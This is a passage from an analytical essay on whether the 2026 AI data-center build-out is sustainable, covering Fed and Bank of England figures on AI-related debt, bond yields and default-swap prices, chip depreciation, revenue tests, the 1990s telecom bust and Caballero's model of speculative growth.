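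Stargate is therefore good evidence that several companies will sign very large contracts for future computing. It is much weaker evidence that anyone has reinvested $500 billion, because the finished part has probably cost a small fraction of that.

### What the central banks count

On November 13, 2026, the US Federal Reserve published a Financial Stability Report with a new section on data-center borrowing. It found that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31% of the year's bond issues by financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed estimated that outstanding debt of this kind, excluding private credit, was more than $1.1 trillion.

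The Fed also examined off-balance-sheet commitments at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, which had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. Residual value guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered, added more than $2 trillion. Fed governor Michael Barr said in a speech that these commitments had grown faster than the recorded debt (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026).

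The $3 trillion is a maximum, and the Fed warns that it is "not directly comparable" with debt. A firm that promises $10 billion a year for ten years has $100 billion of commitments in this count, but at an interest rate of 7% the promise is worth only about $70 billion today. The firm also gets something in return, such as electricity or the use of a building. A guarantee may never cost the firm anything. But these promises would constrain the firms most in a slump, when they would most like to spend less.

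The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. The Bank of England has estimated exposure to the build-out at about $4 trillion. These totals overlap, so they can't be added together. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion from a bank to build a data center, and Meta signs leases worth $12 billion and guarantees $8 billion of the building's value. Adding the developer's debt, the bank's exposure, the leases and the guarantee gives $40 billion for a single $10 billion building.

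The commitments also can't be added to capex, because some spending would be counted twice. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments in September, and some of that will become its capex in later years. But the commitments show better than capex alone how far the firms have bound themselves to continue, because a firm has to pay to get out of a contract, whereas it can cancel a plan for free.

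### What investors charge

The terms on which savers lend are also evidence. Moltzen reports that in the bond sales of autumn 2026, Microsoft paid 6.15% on notes due in 2046, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%. EconoTimes confirms the Oracle figure and adds that the company paid 7% even on debt due in 2029. These firms' bonds due in 2027 carry rates of 0.8% to 4.55%.

Much of that increase has little to do with doubts about AI. The yield on US government bonds, which sets a floor for other borrowers' rates, has risen markedly. *Forget AI, debt has become the main character on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026) links a sell-off in August to worries about public debt. The Fed was also raising rates, and some policymakers had suggested a half-point increase for December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

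Investors' doubts about a particular borrower should appear in its spread, the extra yield it pays over government bonds. 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, that spreads for financially strong companies had barely changed since the Fed's previous report and remained below their long-run median, while spreads for weaker companies had widened slightly. Investors as a whole were therefore not charging companies much more for risk.

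Lenders charged some AI spenders more than others. The companies' notes due in 2046 went on sale within about a week of each other, so the general level of interest rates explains little of the difference between them. Oracle paid 2.5 percentage points more than Microsoft, and Meta paid 1.2 points more than Microsoft. On $10 billion of debt, Oracle's premium comes to $250 million a year. But this gap can't be attributed to AI spending alone, because Oracle's finances were weaker than Microsoft's before the boom.

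A credit default swap is insurance that pays the buyer if a company fails to repay its debts. Its price makes it possible to follow one firm over time. The table uses Moltzen's figures to give the price of insuring $10 million of debt for five years, and the last column adds the payments.

| Borrower | Date | Paid at the start | Paid each year | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | November 2026 | $156,000 | $100,000 | $0.66 million |
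| Oracle | July 2024 | −$260,000 | $100,000 | $0.24 million |
| Oracle | November 2026 | $1 million | $100,000 | $1.5 million |
| CoreWeave | November 2026 | $2.3 million | $500,000 | $4.8 million |

The yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default has risen from roughly 0.5% of the insured amount in July 2024 to 3%. In July 2024, the standard yearly payment was more than the insurance was worth, so the buyer received money upfront. If lenders could expect to recover 40% of their money in a default, a 3% cost would correspond to a yearly default risk of about 5%. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also want a profit for taking it on. Oracle's heavy borrowing and its dependence on OpenAI are much more likely causes of the increase than a general rise in interest rates, which cannot explain most of it.

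The effects of AI and general interest rates can't be fully separated, because the AI boom may itself be raising rates. In CFR's *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, discusses the threat that AI debt poses to the US government bond market. When hyperscalers seek more of the world's savings, they compete with governments and other companies, and all borrowers may have to offer higher interest rates. Anyone who wanted to raise the reinvestment share of the whole economy would run into the same problem on a larger scale.

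So far the cost of borrowing looks too small to stop the build-out by itself. Moltzen points to four bonds, worth $9.5 billion in total, that Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon must repay in the first half of 2027. That is less than two weeks of Amazon's spending at its third-quarter rate. Interest is also a modest part of the cost of equipment that wears out quickly. If a data center loses 25% of its value a year, the last dollar invested must earn about 31 cents a year when borrowing costs 6.15%, and about 34 cents when it costs 8.65%. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a firm facing the higher rate would want about 11% less capital. It would matter far more if lenders refused to lend at any rate, especially to labs and smaller cloud companies without a large older business to fund them.

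## Is it a bubble, and would a crash end the reinvestment?

People who call AI a bubble may mean that the technology does little, that investors pay too much for it, or that the data centers will stand idle once prices fall. Each claim can be true without the others. In 1999 the internet was a productive technology, many internet shares were badly overpriced, and much of the cable laid for it came into use years after the shares collapsed. The third claim matters most for reinvestment, because machines that stay in use keep producing output that their owners can put into more machines.

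### When is a price too high?

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) splits the price of an asset into two parts, P = F + B. F is the present value of the cash the asset will pay, and B is the bubble, which investors pay only because they expect to sell to someone else for more. They will hold the bubble only if they expect B to grow at the rate of return they require. If $40 of a $100 share is bubble and investors require 8%, they must expect that part to be worth $43.20 a year later. If they also see a 10% chance that it vanishes during the year, they must expect it to reach $48 if it survives.

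Nobody can observe F, so a high price may reflect a bubble or a better forecast than the analyst's. Wang and Chen, judging each layer of the industry separately in May 2026, saw bubble-like pricing in privately held model developers, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-center projects. They thought the largest listed suppliers had enough revenue and margin to support much of their value. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, since the paper mainly reviews other work and proposes tests. It also cites evidence that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not lower average returns.

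American shares as a whole look expensive. The Federal Reserve found, 樊 reports, that the S&P 500's price-to-earnings ratio is above its historical median, and that the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds is near the low end of its range. But the ratio of prices to expected earnings has fallen over the past year because profit forecasts have risen. *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (赵, 2026) reports that 87% of respondents to the Fed's survey named AI as an important risk to financial stability, up from 50% in May. Some were worried about AI-driven cyberattacks as well as share prices.

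### How much must the data centers earn?

A more direct check is to compare what AI equipment earns with what it costs. Each year, revenue has to cover depreciation, operating costs such as electricity and staff, and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Suppose the assets are worth $700 billion, a little less than the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, and the required return is 8%.

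| Useful life | Depreciation per year | Return on capital | Revenue needed before operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $117 billion | $56 billion | $173 billion |
| 3 years | $233 billion | $56 billion | $289 billion |

If operating costs took 30% of revenue, the totals would rise to $247 billion and $413 billion. The calculation assumes that a firm keeps its stock of equipment at $700 billion by replacing what wears out. A firm that bought the equipment once and let it run down would need equal annual payments of about $151 billion or $272 billion, since it would have less capital tied up each year. These figures cover roughly one year of spending, so another year at the same pace would add a similar amount.

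About 75% of hyperscaler capex is for AI, according to an estimate cited in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), by St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, who are engineers at Microsoft. Buildings and power connections also last much longer than six years. But the argument over chip lifetimes is so heated because, as the table shows, halving the life of the equipment raises the revenue required by two thirds.

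### How long do chips last?

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the companies assume their equipment will last too long. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports his estimate that the industry could understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, or about $59 billion a year. Microsoft and Alphabet have extended the assumed lives of some servers to between four and six years, while Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months.

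The revenue test depends on a chip's economic life, not its accounting life, which affects only reported profit. A chip that still works reaches the end of its economic life when its rent no longer covers electricity and upkeep, or when a new chip could earn much more from the same scarce power.

So far, chip rental prices favor the companies. Carmen Li, founder of Silicon Data, which tracks those prices, said that certain older chips had become more expensive to rent as new generations arrived. Nvidia still ships chips from two generations back. Older chips can handle much everyday work, such as answering users' requests or adapting existing models, even if they are no longer the best for training the largest models. But today's rental prices reflect a shortage. Duprey points out that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips.

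St. Amant and colleagues describe a different pressure. The price of a token, the small piece of text in which AI companies measure output, keeps falling for any given level of model ability. To earn the same return, providers have to cut their costs just as fast, but much of that cost is hardware they have already bought.

Token prices can fall while chip rents rise if each chip produces more tokens. The Microsoft team found that sorting requests by length and sending them to separate groups of machines roughly halved the number of chips needed in one peak hour of real traffic. If a chip's output doubles while the price per token falls by 40%, the chip earns 20% more. But a fixed amount of work then needs half as many chips, so owners benefit only if demand grows enough to fill the machines.

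Even a chip that works for six years may earn most of its money early. If its earnings fall by 30% a year, it earns about three quarters of its six-year total in the first three years. Spreading its cost evenly over six years would then overstate early profits, as Burry suspects, even though the chip would still be useful at the end.

### The sceptics, then and now

Two warnings from June 2024 shaped the debate. David Cahn of Sequoia, a venture capital firm, calculated that AI needed $600 billion of revenue to pay for the chips then being sold. He took Nvidia's expected yearly data-center sales of $150 billion, doubled them to cover the other costs of the data centers, and doubled the result so that the businesses using the chips would earn a 50% margin. In a Goldman Sachs report that month, Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research, doubted that AI could solve problems complex enough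 to justify about $1 trillion of spending over the coming years.

Both arguments have fared badly as reasons to expect an early end to the boom. Hyperscaler capex has more than tripled since 2024, and Goldman itself now forecasts more than $1 trillion in worldwide AI investment for 2026 alone. Customers have also been willing to pay, which counts against Covello's doubts about AI's usefulness.

Cahn's gap is harder to dismiss. Nvidia's data-center revenue reached $89 billion in the quarter it reported in August 2026, so the same method now gives about $1.4 trillion. This test is too strict while spending is growing, because this year's chips will earn money for several years. But once spending levels off, each year's revenue has to pay for about a year's worth of chips.

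The strongest current sceptical argument concerns who the customers are. In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, Zitron (2026) argues that the hyperscalers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring in tens of billions, and that much of this income depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep paying. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Zitron says the two labs account for over $1 trillion of the contracted future revenue of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Anthropic's filing to sell shares lists more than $895 billion of commitments, including more than $435 billion that it cannot cancel.

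In the newspaper column *Economic view*, Labia (2026) stresses that the boom depends on borrowed money, which would make it harder for the cloud companies to absorb the loss of either lab.

Zitron's total of $4.6 trillion in obligations is a poor measure of the possible damage because it can count the same building twice. But the concern about two large customers does not depend on that total.

### What AI earns now

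Companies reported very fast growth in October 2026. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. Google's growth rate was a record for its cloud division, which counts against Zitron's denial that AI revenue growth is accelerating dramatically.

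Google Cloud's operating income is already net of depreciation and running costs, so it can be used directly in the revenue test. Its annual rate of $44 billion would be an 8% return on about $556 billion of capital, which is more than Alphabet's total capex from 2022 through 2026, including planned spending for the rest of 2026.

The result is impressive but probably overstated. Much of the newest equipment is not yet in use, so its depreciation has not yet reduced profit. The calculation also accepts Alphabet's assumptions about how long its servers will last. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that sales of complete systems built on Google's own chips contributed meaningfully to the growth. Those sales bring in money once, rather than over several years as renting out the machines would. Google Cloud also sells many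 services that have little to do with AI.

Microsoft does not publish its AI revenue. Zitron, citing Bloomberg, puts it at about $34 billion for the year to June 2026, with $24.1 billion, or 71%, from OpenAI. Microsoft's capex that year was about $115 billion. To earn an 8% return, equipment of that value needs to bring in about $28 billion a year if it lasts six years and $48 billion if it lasts three, before operating costs. Microsoft's AI revenue is therefore enough if the equipment lasts six years, but not if it lasts three. The $10 billion that doesn't come from OpenAI is too little in either case.

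This comparison is rough, because the year's revenue came largely from older equipment and some of the new equipment serves ordinary cloud customers. Revenue is also changing quickly. In the following quarter, OpenAI accounted for about $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, or 11% of the total. OpenAI pays partly with money from its own customers and partly with money from investors, and Microsoft's accounts do not show the split. So the 71% is an upper limit on the share of Microsoft's AI revenue that came from OpenAI's investors.

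Shortages are further evidence of demand. Besides Microsoft's statement that demand exceeds supply, Nvidia said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that it expected supply to remain a constraint at least until early 2028. Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence, since they come from the hyperscalers' spending and would be just as high if the hyperscalers were overbuilding. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling 2026) also reports that some AI hardware is sitting in warehouses waiting for electricity. Running machines can therefore be scarce even when there are too many chips, and that scarcity could end quickly once the power arrives.

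### The telecom comparison

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fiber than their customers could use. Their investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP. Many of the new network companies had little income and relied on debt, which they could not repay when the expected traffic failed to arrive in time. Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and American carriers' capital spending fell by about half between 2000 and 2003.

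The cables remained in place after the companies that owned them failed. Most of the new fiber was unused at first, and buyers bought whole networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build. The original investors lost their money, but over the following years the fiber carried the growing traffic from internet video and cloud computing.

By Wachter and Wachter's measure, AI spending has already passed the telecom peak as a share of US GDP. The Fed says only that the pace may soon exceed that of the 1990s.

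AI spending differs from the telecom boom in ways that support each side. Until this year, the largest AI spenders relied much less on debt than the telecom companies had. Customers are also using the chips now, whereas much of the fiber was unused from the start. But if demand for AI fell short, the equipment could lose much of its value before demand recovered, while fiber stays useful for decades. If AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year, only 42% is left after three years without replacement.

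Technical progress made the fiber glut worse, because better equipment at each end let every strand carry many times more data. Sorting AI requests so that half as many chips can handle them is the same kind of improvement. Whether it leaves chips idle depends on how much more AI people use as the price falls.

### How a boom could leave lasting capital

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, a working paper by an MIT economist that he revised in July, gives conditions under which overpriced shares could permanently enlarge the economy. In the model, AI capital does the work of people. If there is one unit of human labor and K_AI units of AI capital, the total labor available is

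N = 1 + γK_AI,

where γ is the amount of work each unit does. Since AI brings in labor along with capital, returns stay level for a while as capital grows. They start to fall again when AI reaches a limit set by data, power or the ability of firms to absorb it.

Owners of capital receive the income from AI labor. They also like wealth for its own sake, so they save more as they get richer and accept a lower return. In the long run, the return they require is

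R = ρ/(1 + θW),

where W is their wealth, ρ their impatience and θ the strength of their taste for wealth. With enough AI capital, owners are rich enough to accept the low return that keeping so much capital requires. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital, with a threshold between them. In Caballero's numerical example, the low level is 1.15, the threshold 1.28 and the high level 1.53.

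An economy at the low level stays there if investors price capital correctly, even though the high level would also be stable. Optimism can move it. Let q be the market price of installed capital relative to the cost of building more. Capital grows at the rate

ψ log q − δ,

where ψ measures how strongly investment responds to price and δ is depreciation. When investors believe that AI will earn more than it really does, q rises and firms build faster. Interest rates rise too, because investment competes for savings.

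The belief then fades as disappointing results come in. Investors who initially expect an extra return of x expect x/(1 + ht) after t years, where h is the speed of learning. If capital passes the threshold before the belief fades too far, prices still fall, but owners now have reason to keep the larger capital stock. If it doesn't, prices drop suddenly, firms replace only some of the capital that wears out, and capital shrinks back to where it began.

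In this model's example, success leaves the economy with a third more capital and about 11% more output, which is far from explosive growth. The economy then stops growing, and owners reinvest only enough to replace what wears out.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Caballero's example uses depreciation of 5% a year, which may suit buildings but is far too low for chips. While AI is expanding, each unit of capital in the example earns 0.089 a year, and wear and tear costs 0.057 at the price that keeps the stock constant. If depreciation is 10% and everything else is unchanged, that cost rises to 0.128. The high level of capital then disappears, because AI equipment earns too little to cover its replacement, however low a return its owners accept.

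At the 25% used in Wachter and Wachter's model, AI capital would have to earn more than five times as much as in Caballero's illustrative example. Real AI equipment may well be that productive, but the idea that capital outlasts a crash depends on its earning enough to keep being replaced.

The saving assumption is just as important. If θ is zero, owners require the same return however rich they are, and the example has only one stable level of capital. Richer households tend to save more of their income, but the effect may be too weak here because pension funds and retirees also own shares in AI companies. In the example, though, the required return need only fall from about 3.0% to 2.6% to support a third more capital.

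Caballero cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell around major AI releases. That fits a future with more saving and lower interest rates, but yields would also fall if investors expected slower consumption growth.

The optimism also has to last a long time. In the successful run, investors initially expect an extra 5 percentage points of return and take 20 years to lose half of that optimism. In the failed run, they lose half in one year, yet it takes about 16 years for their optimism to fall below the minimum needed at the start. The timing would differ with realistic numbers, but the AI build-out is only about three years old.

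The model leaves out debt, so a crash in it causes no defaults and no cuts in bank lending. Owners fund the boom by consuming less. The telecom bust was worse than the crash in the model because firms could not repay what they owed. Leaving out debt matters more as more data centers are built with borrowed money.

Finally, in the model, investment closely follows share prices. This autumn's evidence is mixed. Chinese AI stocks had crashed by late October, with the STAR 50 index down about 40% from its midyear peak, while four of the largest American firms kept to their plans. But those firms do not raise their money in Shanghai, so the Chinese crash is a weak test of how they respond to share prices. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, wiping out $500 billion of value. Alphabet had announced its spending plans before the drop, so its next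 guidance will be a better test.

If a crash stopped the build-out, it would most likely do so through the AI labs. They have no profitable older business, so they would cut their orders when investors stopped funding them. At its latest quarterly rate, Microsoft would lose about 11% of its revenue if OpenAI stopped paying it. Microsoft could rent the machines to someone else, but probably for less, because other cloud companies would also be looking for new customers.
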